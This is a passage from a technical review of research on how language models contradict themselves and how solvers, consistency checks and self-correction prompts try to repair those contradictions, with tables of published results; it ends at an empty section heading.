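The first two lines imply that C is true, so the third contradicts them. Each puzzle also contained at least one irrelevant rule. Islam and colleagues counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer, with "True" and "False" as the alternatives.

All five small instruction-tuned models, which answer directly without reasoning at length first, scored 0.000. They usually answered True. Two larger models of the same type scored 0.000 and 0.003 (one correct answer in 320). Yet all seven made no mistakes on chains of 128 rules when the premises didn't conflict. The nine reasoning models did better but were still unreliable, scoring from 0.075 to 0.725. The position of the contradiction strongly affected some of them. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama answered 90% of puzzles correctly when the contradictory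 line came last and 55% when it came first. Other models did better when it came first.

The results show that many small models draw a confident conclusion from contradictory premises without mentioning the conflict. The zeros do not prove that the models failed to detect it. The prompt never told them to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises were inconsistent, and in classical logic any statement follows from contradictory premises, so even "True" is a defensible answer. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 tokens per response, while the reasoning models had several thousand.

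The contradictory premises came from the prompt, so the models were not contradicting themselves. But a model that checks its own text has a similar task, since a later sentence may conflict only with what several earlier ones imply together. Islam and colleagues did not test any leading closed models, which may do much better.

### Contradictions that are not there

Models can also report a contradiction where there is none. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, studied statements that refer to one another's truth. For example, suppose A is the statement "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "B is true and A is false". This resembles a paradox, but it has exactly one solution, in which A and B are true and C is false. Following the references from one statement to the next leads in a circle, but trying all eight combinations of true and false finds the solution.

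Bae gave puzzles of this kind to four open models, with a prompt that, unlike the one in the previous experiment, explained when to answer "inconsistent". The models gave that answer in 43% of their responses to circular puzzles that had at least one solution. Bae also made a twin of each puzzle by replacing the circular references with fixed truth values, and the models answered "inconsistent" in 16% of their responses to these. When a circular puzzle was inconsistent, they gave that answer 64% of the time. Only a quarter of the circular puzzles were inconsistent, so about two thirds of the "inconsistent" answers to circular puzzles were wrong.

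In the main comparison, which used only puzzles with exactly one solution, the false-alarm rate was 31.0 percentage points higher for circular puzzles than for their twins. The difference ranged from 11.6 points for two of the models to 57.1 points for Gemma-2-9B. The text of the circular puzzles was slightly more predictable to all four models than the text of the twins, so unfamiliar wording does not explain the difference.

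Bae also rewrote the puzzles as logical constraints that did not mention truth. This lowered the false-alarm rate on puzzles with one solution by 36.4 percentage points, but the models then recognised only 16% of the inconsistent puzzles, down from 64%. The rewriting seems to have made the models less likely to report a contradiction, whether or not one existed.

The verdicts on whether a contradiction existed were also unstable. When Bae reran a selection of puzzles one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 of 256 answers stayed the same, even though the software always picked the likeliest next word.

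Statements in ordinary text rarely refer to each other's truth, so the 43% rate does not apply to biographies or news summaries. The false alarms in the 2023 test are a better guide for those texts, although they come from much older models. A false alarm does more harm when a model must then resolve the supposed conflict, because it may drop one of two true claims.

### How inconsistent the leading models are

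*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variations, the average for the five best models fell to about 86%. The highest score was 92.4%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra according to Faisal. Some of the 18 models scored far lower, including one at 18.6%.

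True answers never contradict one another, so the five best models gave conflicting answers in at most about 14% of the families on average. The real share may be lower, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time fails without contradicting itself. But all five scored 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough, which suggests that most of their failures were occasional and that their answers to the same question did conflict.

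Easy questions in general would probably produce fewer failures than these, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the figures reflect how models read pictures more than how they recall facts. The test scores short answers, so it doesn't update the figure of 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, and a leading model today might contradict itself more or less often than that in a long text.

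### Errors that never vary

Comparing a model's answers can expose an error only if the answers differ, so it can't catch an error the model makes every time. Even less consistent errors can be hard to catch. Suppose a model gives the same wrong year for an event 95% of the time, and its answers are independent. Once it has given that year, a second answer will match it 95% of the time, and 20 further answers will all match it 36% of the time. In nearly all other cases, a large majority of the 20 will still give the wrong year.

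An edit can also remove a contradiction but leave a more basic error in place. Vicuna-13B described "American Life" as a song by the rock band Yes from a 1986 album of the same name, but Yes never released such an album. The model then wrote that the song had reached number 9 on the Billboard Hot 100, while its second sentence put it at number 21. The editing procedure kept only the claim that the song had charted. Both sentences made that claim, so comparing them could not reveal that it was false. An examiner might have exposed the error by asking which albums Yes released in the 1980s, but only if Vicuna answered accurately enough to contradict its earlier claim.

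## Experiments in which a separate procedure decides which claim to drop

A detector shows that two claims conflict, but not which one is false. In some experiments, researchers leave that choice to a program outside the model. The model supplies its claims and a confidence for each, and the program finds the smallest change that removes the conflict. Because the program contains no facts about the subject, it can choose well only if the model is less confident in its false claims, or if the rules that link the claims add information the model did not use.

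### How a solver picks the cheapest change

Most of these programs solve a problem called weighted maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). Each claim has a weight, usually the model's confidence in it, and so does each logical rule. Reversing a claim or breaking a rule adds its weight to a total penalty. The solver finds the combination of true and false labels with the lowest penalty.

Suppose a model assigns confidence 0.9 to the claim that a pine is a plant and 0.6 to the claim that a pine is a vertebrate. The rule that no plant is a vertebrate has a weight of 0.8. The last column of the table shows the same conflict with different confidences.

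| Option | Cost if "plant" has 0.9 and "vertebrate" 0.6 | Cost if "plant" has 0.6 and "vertebrate" 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both claims and break the rule | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Drop "vertebrate" | **0.6** | 0.7 |
| Drop "plant" | 0.9 | **0.6** |
| Drop both | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The solver drops the false claim with the original confidences and the true claim with the others, and the result is equally consistent in both cases. If the rule had a weight below 0.6, the solver would leave the contradiction in place both times, because that option would have the lowest penalty.

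Further claims can lead the procedure to keep the true claim. Suppose the model also claims with confidence 0.9 that a pine is a tree, and a second rule of weight 0.8 states that every tree is a plant. Dropping "plant" then also breaks this rule, so its penalty in the last column rises from 0.6 to 1.4, and dropping "vertebrate" has the lowest penalty, at 0.7. Further claims can also favor the false claim. If the model claimed that pines have backbones, for example, the penalty for dropping "vertebrate" would rise.

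### Who supplies the rules

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) asked a question-answering model called Macaw yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. A separate solver dropped "vertebrate", because dropping "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree.

Kassner and colleagues took most of their 2,612 rules from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and filtered them by hand. The solver raised consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers obey, from 72.5% to 96.0%. F1 for Yes answers rose from 69.3% to 85.8%.

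This is a large gain in accuracy, but the conditions were favourable. Macaw answered Yes far too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that make categories exclude each other are well suited to removing such errors. The answer key also favoured the solver, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and derived the others from the same rules, so answers that obey the rules are more likely to match the key. They also tuned the rules' weights to maximise F1 on a separate set of 1,072 labelled facts.

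Another version, without the solver, put three of Macaw's earlier answers about the same animal or plant into the prompt. When these were chosen as likely to clash with the new answer, F1 rose to 79.5% and consistency to 81.0%. Including earlier answers can also spread an error. After wrongly answering that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog.

Writing rules by hand is slow, and nobody could do it for every subject. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) replaced the rules with a natural language inference classifier that compares pairs of answers. Their system, ConCoRD, can also switch to a model's second choice. In their example, a model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The classifier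 detects the conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the model's second choice, Kabul.

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model write its own rules. Their system, REFLEX, turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and asks the model for reasons that would make it true. It then asks the model whether it accepts each reason and whether the reasons imply the statement, and repeats the process for each reason. A single question produces more than 350 statements on average. In one example, the model accepted that giraffes give live birth but was more confident that spiders do. It also accepted that spiders do not. The solver dropped the false claim about spiders, which left giraffes as the correct answer.

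The table gives each system's results before and after the solver's changes. The accuracy column shows F1 for Macaw and the share of correct answers for REFLEX.

| System and test | Source of the rules | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, large Macaw | People | 72.5% → 96.0% | 69.3% → 85.8% |
| ConCoRD, large Macaw | Classifier | 83.5% → 92.0% | 83.1% → 91.4% |
| ConCoRD, large Macaw | People | 83.5% → 93.4% | 83.1% → 86.2% |
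| ConCoRD, Macaw with 3 billion parameters | Classifier | 87.1% → 94.7% | 85.5% → 93.1% |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank questions | The model itself | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| REFLEX, OBQA questions | The model itself | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz questions | The model itself | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

Consistency rose by at least 7 percentage points in every row. Accuracy rose clearly only when the rules came from people or a separately trained classifier, and it hardly changed when the model wrote its own rules. This suggests that much of the gain in the earlier experiments came from information in the rules, and less from resolving conflicts.

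The results are not directly comparable, however, because REFLEX used a different model and was scored only on its final choice for each question, whereas every answer was scored in the Macaw tests. Even without the solver, the REFLEX model had to choose the single option it was most confident in, which already settles any conflict between the options.

The two sets of results for the large Macaw in ConCoRD are a better comparison, because the model and questions are the same and only the source of the rules differs. The hand-written rules gave slightly higher consistency than the classifier's rules but an F1 5 points lower, so higher consistency did not mean higher accuracy here.

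Mitchell and colleagues also tested ConCoRD on questions about images, where it chose between a model's two most likely answers. It raised the accuracy of one model, LXMERT, from 65.6% to 70.6%. Accuracy would have reached 82.4% if ConCoRD had chosen correctly every time the right answer was one of the two, so it achieved about 30% of the possible gain. For a stronger model, ViLT, it achieved about 20%.

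### When the solver drops the true claim

Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". The error came from a group of weak rules that infer an animal from its properties, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or …". Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Each of these answers only weakly suggested a cat, but together they outweighed a strong rule that a rat is not a feline. Kassner and colleagues had added the weak rules because, without them, a solver could satisfy every implication by labelling everything false.

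For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a model has a confidence of 0.8 that a rat is not a cat, and that this answer breaks four rules, each with a weight of 0.3. The penalty is 1.2 for keeping the answer and only 0.8 for reversing it, so the solver reverses it. The solver adds the weights as if each rule were separate evidence, although many animals that are not cats have tails and catch mice.

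In the REFLEX experiments, confident errors could also overturn a correct answer. One question asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model correctly rejected river deltas, but it was very confident in two false claims: that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir, and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. Together these imply that river deltas could always provide fresh water, so the solver accepted that answer too.

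Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had not produced a rule needed to reach the right answer. In another 30% or so, the solver failed to correct a false claim because the model was too confident in it or the evidence against it was weak. Bad rules accounted for about 10%. In one of these, the model inferred from "Some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement" that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

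In a small test with BeliefBank, after the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected all the wrong answers given so far, about six on average. By the end, F1 and consistency were each 2 points higher than the corrections alone would explain, so the solver could use the corrections to improve other answers.

### Repairs that ignore confidence

Two systems from 2026 handle more complicated conflicts, but neither uses confidence to decide between claims. Salla and colleagues gave models a set of facts followed by five to eight related questions, each to be answered "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". A solver checks each answer against the facts and the earlier answers. When it finds a contradiction, it returns a group of conflicting answers, and the language model proposes a repair. The program favours repairs that withdraw the fewest earlier answers, which gives an early mistake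 an advantage over a later correct answer.

One permitted repair keeps the answer but weakens the logical formula that the program extracted from it. This can make the formulas consistent without changing anything a user reads, which may be one reason why accuracy barely changed. Accuracy was sometimes slightly lower than that of models that only reasoned step by step. The share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%, so the models did not become consistent by answering "unknown" more often.

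*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a method for removing contradictions from a set of claims, such as those a system collects from several documents. A language model judges whether the set is consistent. If it isn't, a program repeatedly splits the set until it finds a smallest conflicting group, which becomes consistent if any one of its claims is removed. The program then deletes a small number of claims, including at least one from every such group. This kept substantially more valid claims than asking the language model to judge the whole set at once. The method can also find conflicts among three or more claims, which ConCoRD cannot represent because it compares claims in pairs.

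But the smallest set of deletions isn't always the right one. Suppose one source correctly gives a bridge's opening year as 1931, while two others state that it opened in 1936 and that it was still under construction in 1934. Deleting the true claim resolves both conflicts, whereas keeping it requires deleting the other two. He and colleagues also describe closed chains of claims, each relating one item to the next. If such a chain is inconsistent, deleting any one claim, even a true one, makes it consistent.

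### Ten checks on forecasts

Forecasts let researchers measure how inconsistent a model is. If its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1.1, the error is smaller than if they add up to 1.8. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, most of them with and without step-by-step reasoning. All these models are now long out of date.

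The questions came from prediction markets and news articles and were about events after the models' training data ended. The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

In the table, F(P) is the forecast for P. The last two columns give the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency on each check and Brier score. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

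| Check | What the forecasts should satisfy | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if Q means the same as P | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
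| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q) and at most F(P) + F(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | **0.92** | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
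| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

To compare violations of different checks, Paleka and colleagues used the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They treated each forecast as a price in a market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q gains log q − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. When the forecasts are inconsistent, the trader can move the prices so as to make a profit whatever happens. For a claim x and its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

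V = −2 log( √(F(x) × (1 − F(not x))) + √((1 − F(x)) × F(not x)) ).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so the trader earns a profit of about 0.01 by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. The sum of forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive to probabilities close to 0 or 1.

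Paleka and colleagues counted a test as failed if the profit was 0.01 or more. By this standard, o1-mini failed 24% to 65% of the market tests, depending on the type of check.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) also used guaranteed profit as a test, applying it to forecasts about stock returns. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit whatever happens. These forecasts were also substantially incoherent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold.

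### Better forecasters are more consistent, but repair does not reliably help

The correlations suggest that consistency can help to compare forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. But only one exceeds 0.9, and three are negative. The comparison covers at most 15 forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. They acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

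They also tested whether making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. Their ArbitrageForecaster works as follows:

1. It generates a question related to the original, such as its negation.
2. It asks the model for a forecast on each.
3. It calculates the consistent forecasts to which the trader would move the prices.
4. It returns the new forecast for the original question.

For negation, step 3 averages the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of the original forecast and the one implied by the negated question. The program can also repeat the procedure on the repaired forecasts. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on news questions after four rounds.

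| Check repaired | Average violation of that check | Average violation of all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair reduced violations of the check it targeted. Repairing negation made the forecasts less accurate and more than doubled the average violation of the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131. Repairing paraphrase or expected evidence improved the Brier score slightly, and repairing expected evidence also reduced violations of most other checks. Paleka and colleagues fairly conclude that repair brought no reliable improvement in accuracy or on checks it did not target, though it sometimes improved both.

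Repairing negation is certain to improve only the combined score of a claim and its negation, as in the earlier bridge example. The Brier score in the table covers only the original question, so it may not improve. If a model handles negated questions less well, the repair mixes a worse forecast into a better one. Rewordings of a question are probably about as easy as the original, so averaging over them may mainly cancel random variation.

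A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models does not show that making one model's forecasts consistent will make them more accurate. A model that knows more about elections will tend to forecast them more accurately and give answers to related questions that agree. Repair makes the answers agree without adding any knowledge about elections. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but it is no better than guessing.

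### Confidence depends on how researchers ask for it

Every method that weighs claims by confidence needs a confidence score for each claim, and the same model can give very different scores depending on how researchers obtain them. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) showed this with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026. The researchers gave it 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked both whether each label applied and whether it did not.

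When the model's confidence was read from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in 4. When the model wrote down a probability instead, it rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.293 with the first method and 0.122 with the second. With next-word probabilities, the model was not much more coherent where it was more confident.

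Other models may do better. Jev, which its developer trained to give probabilities, missed by only 0.064 on the same questions. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation were almost perfectly coherent.

Written probabilities can also be too coarse for a solver to choose between conflicting claims. Qwen3.8-27B wrote either 0.95 or 0.05 in 70.1% of its answers. If a model gives 0.95 to each of two conflicting claims, the penalty for dropping either one is the same, and the solver has no basis for keeping the true one unless other claims or rules favour one of them.

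## Experiments in which the model must reconsider its own answer

Unlike a solver, which can only keep or change the claims it receives, a language model can also return to the original question. Researchers study this ability in self-correction experiments, in which a model revises its own answer without outside information. Usually the model answers a question, is told to review its answer, and answers again.

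### What a fair test has to count

Accuracy before and after the review can hide most of what happened. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, get 60 right and then review their answers, with these invented results:

| | Model E | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became right | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy after the review | 60% | 60% | 75% |

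Models E and F both end with the accuracy they started with, but model E changed none of its answers, while model F corrected half of its wrong answers and changed a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Detecting this difference requires counting both the corrections and the new errors.

The balance also depends on where a model starts. If its initial accuracy is a, and it fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

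(1 − a) × f − a × h.

Suppose that a model reviewing its answers corrects a fraction f of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction h of the right ones. At an initial accuracy of 60%, the review helps if f is more than 1.5 times h. At 90%, f must be more than nine times h, because there are nine right answers for every wrong one. At 10%, a model can spoil most of its right answers and still improve its accuracy, because it has so few of them.

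A fair test also needs two controls. One is a neutral message such as "Review your answer", which lets researchers check whether a message that expresses doubt or points out a conflict helps more than a second attempt alone. The other is a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation. A review often takes three responses (an answer, a critique and a revision), and the model could instead answer the question three times independently. If a vote among those answers does equally well, the gain came from the extra attempts, not from the review.

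### The negative result of 2023

Early studies reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on the answer key. The earlier researchers had used the key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of review with and without the key on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The table gives accuracy in percent.

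| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

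Without access to the answer key, no review raised accuracy. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, its accuracy fell by half. The wrong options in that test are often loosely related to the question, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the review message itself pushed the model towards a different option.

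The results for stronger models are less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4-Turbo started at 91.5% on the maths problems and scored between 88.0% and 91.0% after reviewing its answers, depending on the wording of the message. Huang and colleagues gave it only 200 problems, so the smallest drop is a single problem. The safest reading is that reviewing did not help these models and seriously reduced the accuracy of the weaker ones.

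Another reported gain came from a first prompt that explained the task less fully than the later review message did. The Self-Refine paper had reported that self-correction raised scores from 44.0 to 67.0 on CommonGen-Hard, a constrained writing task. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

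### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into three abilities: noticing that a solution is wrong, finding the first wrong step, and producing a correct solution. Li gave each of three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then tested each model again on the problems it had got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed after one review | Fixed with a hint about the location | Fixed within three rounds |
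|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Noticing an error and fixing it were largely separate. GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors but fixed only about a quarter. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its wrong answers when asked directly, yet it fixed 43, including at least 28 it had not recognised as wrong. It probably solved these problems again from scratch and happened to get them right. A model can therefore improve an answer without any sign that it was wrong, but a majority vote over fresh attempts might achieve the same.

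The models generated the location hints themselves, and Li did not check whether the hints pointed to the right step. The hints lowered the share of fixes for GPT-3.5 and Claude but raised DeepSeek's from 5 to 8 out of 30, although Li writes that they hurt all three models.

Li's main conclusion is that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves because the few errors they make are "deeper". DeepSeek more often misread the problem or used faulty logic, while GPT-3.5 mostly made arithmetic slips. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The models classified their own errors. DeepSeek also made only 30 errors, so its true rate of correction could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates.

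Li retested only wrong answers, so the experiment could not measure how often the model would reject a correct answer or replace it with a wrong one. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% on detection. The high figures for three rounds have the same weakness, since each round gave the model another chance to reach the right answer and the test included no answers that were right at the start.

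### Which tasks benefit from a second look

Later work suggests that the result depends heavily on whether the model can check its answer. The clearest case is the satisfiability problem (SAT), in which a model has to label variables true or false so that a whole formula comes out true. For example:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

If a model labels all three variables true, the first two parts of the formula hold but the third fails. Changing y to false solves the problem. Finding a solution to a long formula can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass and shows which part fails.

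*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT and several other tasks. Reviewing their own answers raised SAT accuracy for all five models, from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the review removed about two thirds of the errors.

They also report changes in both directions, so one can calculate how selective the models were, as the table does for two of them. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some with free-form answers and some with multiple choice. HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, consists of expert-level questions, and Stav and colleagues used only multiple-choice ones.

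| Model and task | Accuracy before → after | Share of wrong answers fixed | Share of right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH free answers | 35.3% → 47.0% | 22% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 39.0% → 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | **63%** |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
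| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH free answers | 28.8% → 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | **77%** |

On SAT, both models corrected most of their wrong answers and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones, as successful checking should. Claude Haiku's multiple-choice results on BBEH are a real example of model F. Its accuracy changed by half a point, although it made more than a third of its right answers wrong and corrected a fifth of its wrong ones.

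The HLE result is more misleading because accuracy rose. DeepSeek gained a statistically significant 6.5 points, yet it abandoned 63% of the answers it had got right. It gained only because it started with so few right answers. Replacing most of its answers with guesses could produce a similar pattern, so the gain is poor evidence that DeepSeek recognised its errors.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate each BBEH task by how easily a solver could check an answer. Tasks rated easier to check tended to gain more from a review (rank correlation 0.65), as did tasks that require more reasoning (0.54). Tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, gained nothing or got worse. The ratings are rough, and the study doesn't compare review with a majority vote. However, such one-sided changes on SAT would be hard to explain without some genuine checking.

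Answer format also affects how models revise. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) asked six models the same questions in free-answer and multiple-choice formats and had them revise up to five times. Free answers changed more, and the first one or two revisions fixed many errors, but later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers rarely changed, so the models kept their right answers and also most of their wrong ones. This doesn't hold for every model and prompt, as GPT-3.5's large drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA shows.

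When a task has no single right answer, a model asked to review its answer can change it needlessly. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues, it replaced them in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved slightly.

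These results suggest that reviewing a self-contradiction should help most when the model still has access to the evidence. For example, a model that has counted both six and seven circles in a picture can recount them. But if it has given both 1955 and 1960 as a birth year from memory, it has nothing to check them against, and a review may produce one of those years again, or a third.

### Returning a specific conflict to the model

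A general request to review an answer does not tell the model what might be wrong. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, tested whether more specific feedback helps. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions, in a version with two options per question. Each model received ten documents from a web search, and the procedure was as follows:

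1. The model answers the question using the documents.
2. It breaks its response into separate claims.
3. It labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it.
4. If some documents support a claim and others contradict it, the program returns this conflict to the model.
5. The model answers again.

For comparison, another version only added a general instruction to consider the evidence, without pointing out any specific conflict. The first three columns of figures give percentage accuracy on all questions. The last two cover only the questions on which the procedure found a conflict.

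| Model | Documents only | General instruction | Specific conflicts returned | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.85 | 86.78 | **88.96** | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.21 | 84.47 | **85.24** | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.60 | 83.87 | **85.03** | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.87 | 82.33 | **83.16** | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 |

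Showing the models the specific conflicts worked best for all four, though it beat the general instruction by only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. The changes were also selective. Gemini changed 74% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones, whereas a model that switched at random between the two options would change both equally often.

In one of the fixes, the model was asked which university is the biggest "in the country" and first chose the University of Phoenix. The conflicting documents used different definitions of size, and the model switched to the correct option, which said that the answer depends on the country. In another case, the model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but changed its answer to match several documents that claimed chewing it is also illegal.

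Two other explanations could account for part of the gain. First, the version with specific conflicts, unlike the comparison version, gave the model a second attempt, so a neutral request to answer again might also have helped. Second, the more cautious option was right in the university example. If that is common in TruthfulQA, feedback about conflicts could raise the score just by making a model more cautious.

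More importantly, these conflicts were between documents, not between a model's own claims. The documents contain information that can show which answer is right, while a model that contradicts itself when answering from memory has no documents to check.

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues that comes closer to actual confrontation, three copies of GPT-3.5 solved the same maths problem, were shown one another's solutions and revised their own. Because the copies were the same model, any disagreement between them in effect confronted the model with its own conflicting answers. After two rounds, which took nine responses, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote among nine independent answers. A vote among only three answers reached 82.5%, so the six extra responses used in the discussion added almost nothing.

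The repairs by Salla and colleagues are not a clear test either, because their program favored repairs that withdrew few earlier answers, so the model did not decide on the evidence alone.

A direct test would show a model two contradictory answers of its own, ask it to work out which is right (if either), and count the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. It would compare the result with a neutral review and with a vote among the same number of answers. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran this test.

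### Pressure without evidence

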